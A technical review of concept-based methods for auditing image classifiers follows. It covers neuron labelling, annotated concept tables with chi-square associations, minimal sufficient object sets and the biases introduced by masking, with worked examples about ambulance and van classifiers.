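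Dreyer and colleagues tested how much the cues mattered by generating pictures that contained them but no ox. Pictures with only one cue could easily be distinguished from real ox photographs by their "ox" score. When a picture had all three cues, "ox" was among the network's top five classes more than half the time, so an auditor who tested each cue separately might have wrongly dismissed them all.

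Finding and removing every unit with a given label does not show that the network has stopped using the concept. In the medical example, researchers found units for red skin, rulers and plasters in a network that detects melanoma, and removed 40 of the 512 units in its second-to-last layer. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, but adding a red tint to images of harmless spots still lowered accuracy on them by more than 20%, so the rest of the network evidently carried the same information. Only retraining with artificially added rulers, plasters and red tints made the network much less sensitive to them.

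### Whether a label predicts the unit's activations

A good label should let someone predict which images will activate the unit and which will not. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores do not test this. Suppose a unit responds to pets, and the test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. People who see only the images that activate the unit will give "animal" a perfect score because it describes all of them, although it is too general. A score based only on images that fit the label will be perfect for "dog" because every dog activates the unit, although the label is too specific. Intersection over union (IoU) avoids both errors, with 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

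The researchers tested 18 scores by deleting half of a correct label's matches or adding as many false ones. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five passed, including IoU and the ordinary correlation between label and activation. On units with known labels, correlation was best at identifying the correct label. These results support IoU, the score Network Dissection uses, but they weaken the evidence from the human checks of Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect, which relied mainly on strongly activating images.

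How much recent methods seem to have improved depends on the score used. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) searches for a unit's label much as Carnemolla and colleagues search for descriptions of a class. A language model repeatedly revises the label to raise the unit's average activation on five generated pictures. After ten rounds, the label may have changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". On ResNet-50, pictures generated from LINE's labels activated the unit more than control images did 97% of the time, compared with 87% for CLIP-Dissect. But a label that is too specific can do well on this test, and LINE already searches for labels using nearly the same measure.

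Zaigrajew and colleagues also report the correlation between a unit's activations on real images and an image-text model's scores for how well each image fits the unit's label. The average was 0.081 for their method and 0.033 for CLIP-Dissect. These correlations may be low partly because of errors in the image-text model's scores, but neither set of labels would help much in predicting how strongly a unit responds to an ordinary photograph.

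### Units with several meanings and labels that depend on the images

Labels predict so poorly partly because many units respond to several unrelated things, so a single label covers only part of what the unit does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes these mixed responses to the overlap between stored concepts that sparse autoencoders try to undo. A user can label a sparse autoencoder's features in the same way as units.

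Labels also depend on the images used to find them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 123 units of a scene classifier with two different parts of Broden. Sixty units got very different labels. One unit was labeled "pool table" with the first part and "horse" with the second.

*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that, with enough images, the best label on a sample will also be close to the best on new images, but only if the sample and the new images come from the same source. The user should therefore label the ambulance classifier's units with street photographs like those it will be used on. If those photographs have no masks, CLIP-Dissect or a segmentation model can supply the labels. For any unit that matters to the audit, the user should look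 at photographs that activate it moderately as well as those that activate it most.

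## Asking about combinations and absences of concepts

The formulas that describe a single unit can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. To ask about such combinations or absences for a whole class, a user can turn the sample images into a table with a row for each image, a column for each concept, and a final column for the class that the classifier assigned. The user can then calculate from the table whether an ambulance classifier relies on a stripe together with a flashing light. New questions don't require running the classifier again, but the answers depend on how the table was filled in.

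### Growing a tree from object contributions

Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka (2018) introduced an early version, GIRP, in *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning*. They used a segmentation model to divide 400 photographs of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms into named objects. They then covered objects with noise and recorded how the scene classifier's scores changed. To fill the table, they fitted a linear model that estimated how much each object contributed to each score.

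GIRP then divides the images by whether they contain a particular object. The strength of a split on object $i$ is

$$|G_i| = \left|\frac{1}{|S_L|}\sum_{j \in S_L} c_{ij} - \frac{1}{|S_R|}\sum_{j \in S_R} c_{ij}\right|,$$

where $S_L$ and $S_R$ are the images without and with the object, and $c_{ij}$ is its contribution in image $j$. Suppose sofas add 0.4 to the living-room score on average where they appear, and cushions add 0.1. An absent object adds nothing, so the tree splits on sofas first. It then repeats the search within each half, where the ranking may be different. Cushions might matter more in rooms with a sofa than in rooms without one, which is how the tree represents combinations.

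A tree grown this way also fits chance patterns in the sample. GIRP therefore removes the weakest branches one at a time to produce a series of smaller trees, then keeps the one with the greatest total split strength on images not used to grow the tree. A split whose effect reverses direction on those images lowers the total.

The most important objects were cabinets for kitchens, sofas for living rooms, beds for bedrooms and toilets for bathrooms. The combination of sofa, cushion and fireplace identified living rooms with an accuracy of 0.958, and cabinet, stove and dishwasher identified kitchens perfectly. However, a group could contain as few as 20 images, so 0.958 could mean 23 correct out of 24. People would also call a room with a sofa, cushions and a fireplace a living room, so the rule would be accurate even if the classifier used something else. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that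 they had no measure of the tree's fidelity to the classifier and no confidence intervals for the splits.

### Filling the table with people's descriptions

GIRP's table has no column for a concept such as an orange stripe. SEFA, from Soilis's thesis, and its successor SECA, by Balayn and colleagues, instead fill the table with descriptions from people.

SECA starts with a random sample of images and computes a SmoothGrad saliency map for each. Annotators see the image beside a copy with the saliency map laid over it. They draw a box around each highlighted thing and describe it with one noun and some adjectives, such as "cross" and "blue". In the thesis version, annotators were not told which class the classifier had assigned, because knowing it might influence what they noticed.

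People use different words for the same thing, so SECA merges synonyms after correcting the spelling. It represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects how the word is used in text, groups similar words with k-means, and names each group after its most central word. This correctly merged "tooth" with "teeth" and "belly" with "stomach", but it also grouped "antenna", which referred to a lobster's antenna, with words about network equipment.

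The merged words become columns of ones and zeros. Here are three invented rows:

| Image | Stripe | Orange | Orange stripe | Light | Assigned class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Ambulance |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Moving van |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Ambulance |

The second vehicle has a white stripe and an orange door. Its entry under "orange stripe" must be 0 even though both words apply to it, so SECA keeps a separate column for each noun-adjective pair. Soilis also tried replacing each 1 with the average saliency inside the box. The top ten concepts stayed nearly the same for pedestrians, and seven of the ten stayed the same for vehicles, whose maps were noisier.

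### From counts to an association

SECA uses a chi-square test to check whether a concept and the assigned class are independent. Suppose annotators found a salient stripe in 90 of 150 images labelled ambulance and 15 of 150 labelled moving van. That makes 105 images with a stripe, so if stripes had nothing to do with the label, one would expect 52.5 in each class. The test compares the observed counts $O_i$ with the expected counts $E_i$ in all four cells:

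$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i} = \frac{37.5^2}{52.5} + \frac{37.5^2}{52.5} + \frac{37.5^2}{97.5} + \frac{37.5^2}{97.5} \approx 82.$$

With two classes, chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this association is very unlikely to be an accident. The value of $\chi^2$ also grows with the number of images, and Cramér's V removes that effect:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \cdot \min(r-1,\, c-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{82}{300}} \approx 0.52.$$

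Here $N$ is the number of images, $r$ is the number of classes and $c$ is the number of values a concept can take, which is always two.

V has no sign, so the user must look at the counts to see which class a concept goes with. This is easy to get wrong for a combination. For the vehicle classifier, Balayn and colleagues report a V of about 0.50 between stripes and ambulances, but also a V of 0.44 between vans and "stripe AND NOT light". If the classes are equal in size, both associations can hold only if about a third of vans had a salient stripe without a light, and at least four in five ambulances had a salient stripe, nearly always with a light. That seems unlikely, and the second association may be with ambulances instead. Reporting the share of each class that has the concept or combination beside every V would show which class it goes with.

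### Adding AND and NOT

For each concept that passes the test, SECA adds a column for its absence, with the ones and zeros swapped. For each pair of these concepts, it adds a column with a one where both are present. It then applies the same test to the new columns. Users can also write longer queries.

The absence of a single concept always has the same V as its presence, because swapping the ones and zeros only relabels the cells. NOT is informative in combinations such as "white bag AND NOT long hair".

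Pairs need more care, because a pair's association with a label can come from just one of its concepts. In one of Soilis's runs, "stripe" had a V of 0.51, "window AND stripe" 0.49 and "stripe AND tire" 0.44. Most vehicles have windows and tyres, so these pairs probably just select the images with a stripe, leaving some out. To check whether the light adds anything in the invented example, the user could test whether "light" is still associated with the ambulance label within the 105 images that have a salient stripe.

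SECA can also miss a pair that matters, because it combines only concepts that passed the test alone. In the earlier example where only the combination of bag and hair determined the label, neither concept would pass. Soilis's earlier version would avoid this problem because it tested every pair that occurred in the table, but it ran far more tests. The pedestrian table allowed 1,265 queries, or 3,932 with NOT. At the 5% level, that many tests could produce about 63 or 197 false alarms, respectively.

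Both versions ignore concepts with a V below 0.2, which removes most of these false alarms. With 300 images and two classes, a V of 0.2 corresponds to a $\chi^2$ of 12, which is exceeded by chance about once in 1,900 tests. Testing 3,932 queries should therefore produce about two false alarms, or about ten with three classes.

### Rules and decision trees

To find combinations of three or more concepts, SECA uses Apriori, an algorithm that shops have used to find products that customers buy together. A combination cannot be more common than its rarest member, so Apriori can discard rare concepts early and doesn't have to check every combination. SECA ranks the resulting rules by lift:

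$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{concepts and class})}{P(\text{concepts})\,P(\text{class})}.$$

A lift of 1 means no association. In the invented example, the stripe has a lift of $0.30/(0.35 \times 0.5) \approx 1.7$. A blue cross that is salient in 30 ambulances and no vans would have a lift of 2, the highest possible with classes of equal size, although its V would be only 0.33. A concept salient in one ambulance and no vans would also have a lift of 2.

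Soilis ran into this problem with the fish classifier, where the top 20 rules all had a lift of 3.19. When he kept only rules that applied to at least 20% of the images, nine of the top ten matched the chi-square results. A high threshold could hide a rare spurious cue, so an auditor should try several thresholds.

SECA can also fit a decision tree that predicts the assigned class from the table. For the pedestrians, Balayn and colleagues had 78 elements but only 300 rows, and found that the tree overfitted. The most important feature, "long", had an importance of 0.275. The next, "road", had only 0.058, but still ranked above "neck" and "ear", which had been more relevant in the other tests. One branch predicted "male" with 96% accuracy for 25 images in which annotators had not marked "long", "ear", "background", "black" or "road", which describes what is missing from the table more than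 what the classifier uses.

A tree can also leave out a concept that matters. When the researchers planted yellow dates in one class and white dates in the other, "yellow" had an importance of 0.92 in the tree and "white" only 0.05, because "white" adds almost no information once the tree has split on "yellow". With this little data, only the first few splits are worth reading. Soilis suggested growing GIRP's type of tree on the richer table, which would at least add a check on held-out images.

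### Planted dates and colours

To test the method against a known answer, the researchers created collections of pedestrian photographs with text stamped on them and trained a network on each collection to predict gender. The networks were at least 98.98% accurate on test images, compared with 76% for a network trained on the original photographs, so they had learned to use the text. Soilis annotated 200 images from each collection.

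| Text on women's images | Text on men's images | Leading concepts, with V |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Date and time | Hour 0.93, minute 0.93 |
| White date | Yellow date | Yellow year 0.96, yellow 0.94, white 0.83 |
| Date alone, or date, time and city | Date and time, or date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute 0.50, city AND NOT hour 0.46, city AND hour 0.45 |
| White date, or yellow date and time | Yellow date, or white date and time | Yellow hour 0.60, white minute 0.53 |

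In the third collection, cities and times are equally common in both classes, so the network had to use their combination. The Vs look modest because each combination appears in only half of one class, which limits V to about 0.58 when the classes are the same size. The results are close to that limit.

The first collection shows why the researchers added NOT. On women's images, the saliency maps often failed to highlight the date and instead marked the place where the time would have been on a man's image. "Day" had a V of only 0.24. Soilis concluded that the network was detecting whether a time was present, which "NOT hour" expresses. This conclusion rests on inspecting the maps, because "NOT hour" necessarily has the same V as "hour".

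These tests show that SECA can recover a strong cue of each kind, but not how well it finds weak ones. The annotators were the researchers themselves, who knew which cues they had planted.

Another test used photographs of men from the front and women from behind. As expected, the leading concepts changed from long and short hair to any visible hair for women (0.71) and the neck (0.61) and cheek (0.48) for men.

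### Fish, vehicles and the comparison with ACE

The fish task is to classify images as lobster, great white shark or tench, a freshwater fish usually pictured in an angler's hands. Balayn and colleagues compared a network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes with a copy trained further on these three alone, expecting the copy to rely more on backgrounds. In the copy, "blue water" had a V of 0.71, "grass" 0.58 and "plate" 0.35. They write that such concepts were not relevant in the original network, but their results list "water" there at 0.60 and "white plate" at 0.31. If the associations reflect reliance, the further training seems to have strengthened an existing reliance on backgrounds.

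For ambulances and moving vans, the original network's leading concept was the stripe (0.50). After further training on the two classes, the leading concept was the light (0.61). The side of a vehicle was associated with "ambulance" when a stripe was also salient, and with "moving van" when the chassis was also salient.

ACE, which clusters image segments, mostly returned colours on these tasks. For ambulances, its groups included black bumpers, black or grey tyres and "orange or red", which may have been the stripe. The researchers had to name ACE's groups themselves, and many contained several different things. They concluded that SECA finds more concepts than ACE, and more useful ones.

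The two methods are hard to compare directly because they answer different questions. SECA identifies concepts that separate ambulances from vans, while ACE, applied to the original network, identifies concepts that raise the ambulance score, whatever the other class is. Annotators marked "black" in 83% of ambulances and 75% of vans, so its V is only 0.09, but its TCAV score for ambulances was 1.0. Black tyres could raise the ambulance score without helping to tell an ambulance from a van. An auditor who wants to know everything the ambulance score depends on should check both V and how often each concept is salient within the class.

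### How many images, and who should describe them

To find out how many images SECA needs, the researchers annotated 800 images per task. They used 400 to produce a reference list of concepts, then checked how much of it they could recover from smaller samples.

| Images annotated | Concepts recovered |
|---|---|
| 100 | Nearly all with V above 0.4 |
| 200 | At least 90% of those with V above 0.2 |
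| 300 | Nearly all with V above 0.2 |

The reference list was SECA's own output, so these figures measure only the method's consistency, and a method that was consistently wrong would score equally well.

Larger samples led to more mistakes about weak concepts because of the significance test. With 100 images and two classes, a concept needs a V of about 0.20 to pass, but with 300 images it needs only about 0.11. Many weak concepts fall near this lower threshold, so whether they pass depends on the sample.

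A trained person took three to five hours to annotate 300 images. Balayn and colleagues also hired online workers, who took an average of 28 minutes to annotate ten images. The experiment used three workers per image, so 300 images would take about 42 hours of paid work.

At the finest level of detail, about half of the workers' concepts matched one on the trained annotators' list (precision 0.48), and the workers found about three-fifths of that list (recall 0.61). The researchers attribute most of the gap to vocabulary. Workers wrote "oyster" or "shrimp" where the trained annotators had written "shellfish", and the automatic matching counted these as different concepts. When the researchers merged the trained annotators' terms into broad categories, recall rose to 1.0, which supports this explanation. But precision rose only to 0.57, and nobody matched the two lists by hand to check how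 much of the gap came from vocabulary.

Differences in vocabulary also affect the explanation. If half of the annotators in the invented example had written "band" instead of "stripe", and SECA had not merged the words, each column might have had 45 ambulances and 8 vans, which would lower the V from 0.52 to 0.32. Similarly, in the copy trained on backgrounds, separate parts of the shark had Vs of 0.65 or less, below the 0.74 for the background, but joining them with OR gave 0.83. A user should therefore compare concepts at the same level of detail before concluding that a network relies more on the water than on the shark.

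### What a zero in the table means

A zero under "long hair" means that no annotator described long hair in a highlighted region. The pedestrian may have short hair, or long hair that the saliency map did not highlight. "White bag AND NOT long hair" covers both groups, so its association with "male" does not show how the classifier labels people with white bags and short hair.

A second set of columns would fix this by recording what is visible anywhere in the image. The user could then separate pedestrians with no visible long hair from those whose long hair is visible but not salient. This needs more annotation, but only for the concepts in the query.

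A value of one can also mislead. In the planted collection with city names, "coat" passed the significance test with a V of 0.19, because annotators marked it in 13% of the women's images and 2% of the men's. The network was using the text, and the coats happened to be next to it. Soilis also notes that maps sometimes highlighted only part of a person's hair. The annotators wrote "long hair", but the network may not have been sensitive to its length.

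### Whether the saliency maps can be trusted

The whole table depends on the saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. In another, they trained a network on shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise its training images. A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both cases.

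Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomised, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same maps. Its maps also looked like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training. Integrated gradients were harder to judge because the signs of their values changed almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird in the picture after much of the network had been randomised.

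An insensitive map would be particularly harmful in SECA. Ambulances have stripes with sharp edges, and most vans do not. If the map simply highlighted edges, annotators would describe stripes on ambulances, and "stripe" would get a high V even if the classifier ignored stripes.

SECA's use of SmoothGrad reduces this risk, since Adebayo and colleagues found that SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. The fish experiment is also reassuring, because only five of the ten leading concepts stayed the same when the network's training, but not the task, was changed. A user can run a similar check by annotating 50 images with maps from an untrained network. If "stripe" is still associated with ambulances, the association comes from the photographs, not the classifier.

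Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that weight-test results depend on the images and the task. In its experiments on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation also passed. The tests therefore cannot show which method gives the more accurate map. A map can also respond to the network's weights and still miss a cue, as SmoothGrad did with the planted dates. A cue that no map highlights does not appear in the table.

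### Steps that vision-language models could take over

In 2021, Balayn and colleagues considered automatic annotation too crude for this task. Vision-language models can now do much of it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) has a language model write 25 visual concepts for each class, including parts, textures and surroundings. CLIP then scores how well each concept matches each part of an image. These scores form a table $S$, with a row for each image location and a column for each concept, and the method looks for a matrix $W$ such that

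$$A \approx S W^{T},$$

where $A$ holds the classifier's activations at those locations. CRAFT has to find both tables and leaves the user to name the concepts. Here the names are fixed in advance and only $W$ is learned, so there are no synonyms to merge.

*CE-FAM* (2025) adds a second branch to the classifier, which uses the same activations and is trained to imitate the output of a vision-language model. The branch predicts which concepts are in an image and where, and the method then measures how much each region affects the class score. It needs no annotated images and could replace both the saliency map and the person describing it. However, such methods can depend on the type of network. Elisha and colleagues locate concepts only in convolutional networks and leave vision transformers as an open problem.

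The concept scores from these two methods could fill SECA's table if the user chose a threshold for counting a concept as present, although neither method was designed for this. The chi-square tests and the AND and NOT columns would work as before. Because annotation would take less work, the table could have thousands of rows instead of 300, which would make decision trees more reliable. It would also be practical to record what is visible outside the salient regions.

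For exploration, a fixed vocabulary has the same weakness as the attribute lists of Elisha and colleagues. It would be better to show a vision-language model the highlighted regions and let it describe them freely, as SECA's annotators did, although synonyms would then need to be merged again.

The model's mistakes may also depend on the class. A model that recognises an ambulance might report a stripe where there is none, because ambulances usually have one, and this would raise V for the concepts people expect. Showing the model only the highlighted region, without the rest of the vehicle, should reduce these mistakes. A person could then describe about 50 of the same regions without seeing the model's answers, and compare how often their answers differ for ambulances and for vans.

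## Deriving rules for a class and querying them in ordinary language

A table of annotated concepts can show that stripes occur with the ambulance label, but not that a stripe would be enough to produce it. Vasu and colleagues test for sufficiency by blurring everything in a photograph except a few objects and checking whether the class score stays high. They then combine the results from many photographs into rules for the class. The user needs access to the class scores and a mask for every object.

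The approach began with single images. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid and searched for minimal groups of squares that kept 90% of the class probability. For 80% of the ImageNet validation images, ten squares or fewer (about a fifth of the picture) were enough. Some images had several such groups. The paper reports an average of about two non-overlapping groups per image, but its breakdown lists only one for 79% of the images, so the true average is probably lower.

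Seeing several groups at once helped people predict the network's output. Participants chose which of two partly covered images would get the higher score. With a diagram of the groups and of how the score fell as squares disappeared, they answered 8.6 out of ten questions correctly on average. With two kinds of saliency map, they averaged 5.3 and 5.4, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

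But squares, like pixel positions, have no fixed meaning across photographs, so rules for a class need named objects. Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava's *POEM* (2022) extracted patterns such as "if bed then bedroom", which apply when a photograph contains a bed and the network gives weight to that region. Vasu and Tadepalli's *Global Explanations for Image Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (2024) proposed explaining scenes through sets of relevant objects, a proposal that became the method described here.

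### Finding minimal sufficient sets

The aim is to find the minimal sets of objects that keep at least 95% of the class score. A photograph with 20 objects has more than a million possible sets, so Vasu and colleagues use a beam search, which follows only the most promising ones:

1. Blur the whole photograph.
2. Restore one object at a time and record the class score each time.
3. Put aside any set that reaches 95% of the original score.
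4. Keep the three highest-scoring sets among the rest, and add another object to each.
5. Repeat until there is nothing left to extend, then delete any set that contains a smaller sufficient one.

With 20 objects and sets of up to four, this takes at most 182 queries to the classifier, so it is practical for a web service. The software also softens the edges of the masks, because a sharp outline could reveal the hidden object. In the experiments, most minimal sets had about three objects. The search tried no more than five additions to each set, so it could easily miss a sufficient set in a cluttered room.

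### From photographs to a class formula

The next step is to find a short list of sets that covers every photograph of the class. Here is an invented example with five photographs that a network labels as ambulances:

| Photograph | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | light |
| 2 | light; stripe and cross |
| 3 | light; stripe and cross |
| 4 | stripe and cross; cross and window |
| 5 | cross and window |

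The greedy set-cover algorithm repeatedly picks the set that covers the most photographs not yet covered. "Light" covers three, as does "stripe and cross". If the algorithm picks "light", photographs 4 and 5 remain, and "cross and window" covers both. The formula for the class is then

$$\text{light} \lor (\text{cross} \land \text{window}),$$

where ∨ means OR and ∧ means AND. The first clause covers 60% of the photographs and the second covers 40%.

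If the algorithm had broken the tie the other way, photographs 1 and 5 would have remained. They have no set in common, so the formula would have needed three clauses. Two equally valid runs can therefore give different formulas, and a formula can omit a set that the network uses. For example, "stripe and cross" is sufficient in three of the five photographs but is missing from the shorter formula. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard in general, but the greedy algorithm's formula is never more than roughly $\ln N$ times as long, where $N$ is the number of photographs.

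A user with white-box access can also derive rules from a network's last layer. The method in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) turns the units in that layer into the terms of logical rules, then uses causal tests to match those units to visual concepts.

### Reading the bedroom formula

Vasu and colleagues published a formula for bedrooms in ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined the objects. It joins the clauses below with OR, leaving out any that cover less than 3% of the photographs:

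| Clause | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| Bed alone | 26% |
| Bed and wall | 25% |
| Bed, wall and floor | 3% |
| Wall and background | 7% |
| Wall and sofa | 5% |
| Wall alone | 4% |

The clause "wall AND bed" adds information here, although in ordinary logic "bed OR (wall AND bed)" is just "bed". It covers photographs in which the bed and wall together kept 95% of the score but the bed alone did not. Because the sets are minimal, no two of the three clauses with a bed can apply to the same photograph. Their percentages can therefore be added, and the bed belongs to one of these sets in 54% of the photographs.

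The clauses without a bed are harder to accept. In 4% of the photographs, the wall alone kept 95% of the bedroom score, and two other clauses combine the wall with a sofa or with the background. A wall hardly distinguishes a bedroom from a kitchen, so the network may have learned something about bedroom walls, such as their colour, or it may still have recognised the blurred bed.

The formula also doesn't work as a checklist for new photographs, since nearly every indoor scene contains a wall. *Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, counts a test photograph as covered only if one of the photograph's own minimal sets matches a rule. Finding those sets requires running the search on the new photograph using the classifier's scores.

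### One list for several classes

To cover several classes at once, Vasu and colleagues arrange the minimal sets in an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that fits a photograph determines its class. At each step, the algorithm assigns every remaining set to the class for which it is most often sufficient and counts the photographs of other classes that it would also capture. It adds the set with the fewest such errors to the list and breaks ties by coverage. The last rule assigns any photographs that no earlier rule fits to the most common class.

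If some ordering of the sets reproduces the classifier's labels perfectly on the sample, this procedure will find one. But it puts accuracy before coverage. Suppose "ladder" is sufficient for two moving vans and nothing else, while "wheel and window" is sufficient for 40 moving vans and one ambulance. The procedure puts "ladder" on the list first. The first rules on the list can therefore be ones that fit only a few photographs and may not apply to new ones.

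### How well the rules match the classifier

Vasu and colleagues tested the method on the ten largest scene classes in ADE20K and on Pascal-Parts, where the masks outline parts of objects. They explained two networks, the convolutional network VGG-19 and the vision transformer ViT-B. Both were about 90% accurate.

Two ratios measure fidelity. Fidelity⁺ is the share of the class score that remains after blurring every object in the minimal sets, so lower is better. Fidelity⁻ is the share that remains when only one minimal set is left visible, so higher is better. The last column shows how often the ordered list agreed with the network on validation photographs.

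| Images and network | Fidelity⁺ | Fidelity⁻ | List agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, VGG-19 | 0.113 | 0.992 | 73.5% |
| ADE20K, ViT-B | 0.314 | 1.029 | 75.7% |
| Pascal-Parts, VGG-19 | 0.219 | 0.961 | 50.3% |
| Pascal-Parts, ViT-B | 0.339 | 0.955 | 53.5% |

The search accepts a set only if it keeps 95% of the score, so Fidelity⁻ averages above 0.95 are to be expected. Fidelity⁺ is more informative. ViT-B kept about a third of its score after everything the explanation named was blurred, which Vasu and colleagues take as a sign that the rules capture only part of what this network uses. VGG-19 on ADE20K kept a small share of its score on average, but the share varied a lot between photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.297. The study did not compare these figures with the effect of blurring an equal area of other objects, so some of the fall in score may come from the amount of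 blurring.

Both ratios and the 95% test also depend on the kind of score used. The pseudocode uses logits, the raw scores from which a network computes its probabilities. Adding 90 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it turns a fall from 10 to 6, which keeps 60% of the score, into a fall from 100 to 96, which keeps 96%. An auditor should therefore use probabilities instead.

For the classes "street" and "bedroom", 20 clauses covered about 85% of the validation photographs. Coverage depends heavily on the label vocabulary. *Beyond Local Explanations* reached 99.3% on a collection of car photographs, but with only nine labels, such as "wheel" and "bumper". Nine labels can form only 511 sets, so a new photograph's minimal set is quite likely to be on the list already. Coverage was lower with the 150 labels of ADE20K, where one kitchen rule, "background and cabinet and wall",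 covered 15% of the training photographs and 3% of the test photographs.

The car and bird collections had no part masks, so the researchers outlined parts by hand in 15% of the images and copied the labels to the rest automatically. For each unannotated image, the software finds a similar annotated one, cuts the unannotated image into 60 segments and matches each segment to a labelled part. The method therefore works without full annotation, but if the software mislabels a door as a hood, the door will appear in the rules as a hood.

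### The claim to explain 85% of behaviour

Vasu and colleagues write that the ordered list for ViT-B, which scores 75.69% on ADE20K, explains "about 85% of its behavior". They appear to have divided 75.69% by the network's own accuracy of about 90%, which gives 84%. Dividing is a mistake because they define the 75.69% as agreement with the network's decisions, including its wrong ones, so the list reproduces about 76% of the network's behaviour on these photographs.

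The division would not be valid even if the 75.69% were the list's accuracy against the true labels, because the list and the network could then agree on anywhere from 65.7% to 85.7% of the photographs. Agreement would be lowest if they were both right on only 65.7% and never gave the same wrong answer. It would be highest if they were both right on 75.7% and gave the same wrong answer on another 10%.

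On Pascal-Parts, the list's predictions differed from those of both networks on nearly half of the photographs. A single clause may still correctly describe the photographs it came from, but the whole list is too unreliable for predicting the network's output.

### What blurring leaves behind

A sufficiency test assumes that the blurred part of the image gives the network no information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that they could still roughly tell what was in ImageNet photographs after blurring them completely. A network may be able to do the same. If so, the rules will credit visible objects with evidence that comes from the blurred ones.

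The method has no safeguard against this, because its definition of a sufficient set excludes the empty set. Suppose a bedroom photograph keeps 96% of its score when everything is blurred. The test doesn't work on this photograph, but the search still restores one object at a time, and each object that does not lower the score below 95% becomes a minimal sufficient set by itself. Some of the 4% of bedrooms that the formula explains by "wall" could be cases like this.

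Blacking out the rest of the image creates the opposite problem. Jain and colleagues covered parts of ImageNet photographs with black squares, and a ResNet-50 began to predict classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". Once a quarter of the image was black, its predictions were largely unrelated to the picture, even when the least relevant regions were covered first. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it.

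The fill also changes the explanations. Shitole and colleagues found that smaller regions were sufficient when the rest of the image was blurred than when it was blacked out. They suspect that the edges of the black squares confused the network, but information leaking through the blur would have the same effect, and their comparison cannot separate the two causes.

Vision transformers offer a better option because they process an image as a set of patches. Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to hide, and the network's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class. This method requires being able to modify how the network runs. Blacking out patches also disrupted transformers less than ResNets. This may partly explain ViT-B's higher Fidelity⁺, since a network that is less disrupted by missing regions can make better use of those that remain.

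A correction that needs only the scores comes from Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. In one of their examples, a transformer changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan, although the tumour was still visible. They take the logits $z$ for masked images and fit an adjustment

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

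so that the adjusted prediction matches the network's prediction for the unmasked image. The adjustment reduced the bias on several medical datasets and improved the explanations for the brain scans. With ten classes it has 110 numbers to fit. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes it would have about a million, too many for a small sample unless the user simplifies $W$. It also corrects only the scores, so it cannot remove information that a blurred bed still gives away.

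For an audit, the simplest precaution is to score a fully blurred copy of every photograph before starting the search. If much of the class score remains, the blur is too weak. It also makes sense to repeat the search with a plain grey fill and trust the sets that are sufficient in both searches.

### What suffices and what would change the prediction

A user can know what is enough for a prediction without knowing what would change it. Suppose a network labels a vehicle an ambulance if it has a flashing light or both a stripe and a cross, and a photograph shows all three. The minimal sufficient sets are the light alone and the stripe with the cross. To change the label, one has to remove the light and either the stripe or the cross.

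*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* computes both abductive and contrastive explanations. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the label when all others are erased, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the label. In the ambulance example, every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set. This always holds if restoring an erased concept never changes the original label to another, and one of the paper's algorithms uses this property to find both kinds of set together.

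The method erases concepts from the network's activations instead of blurring objects, so it needs white-box access but no masks. It has four steps:

1. Pass sentences that mention a concept, such as "harbour", through CLIP and average the results to get a vector for the concept.
2. Fit a linear map that translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation, and another that translates them back.
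3. Change the translated activations as little as possible so that the strength of the erased concepts falls to zero.
4. Translate the result back and run the last layer to see whether the label changes.

For some photographs that a network correctly labelled as ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient for that label, and "forest" alone was sufficient for some photographs of deer. Neither is part of the object being labelled, so an auditor would want to test both as spurious cues.

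A concept can also have a negative strength, meaning the photograph resembles it less than an average image does. In one deer example, the label changed after the researchers erased "rack", which had a positive strength, and "industrial", which had a negative one. Negative strengths give the method a limited way to represent absence, which the rules of Vasu and colleagues lack. But an image can be less industrial than average and still contain industrial objects, so the method cannot directly answer a query such as "white bag AND NOT long hair".

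A single photograph can have hundreds or thousands of these explanations. One combination of algorithms found an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets for each correctly classified car. Sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more photographs than longer sets did, so reading them first is reasonable.

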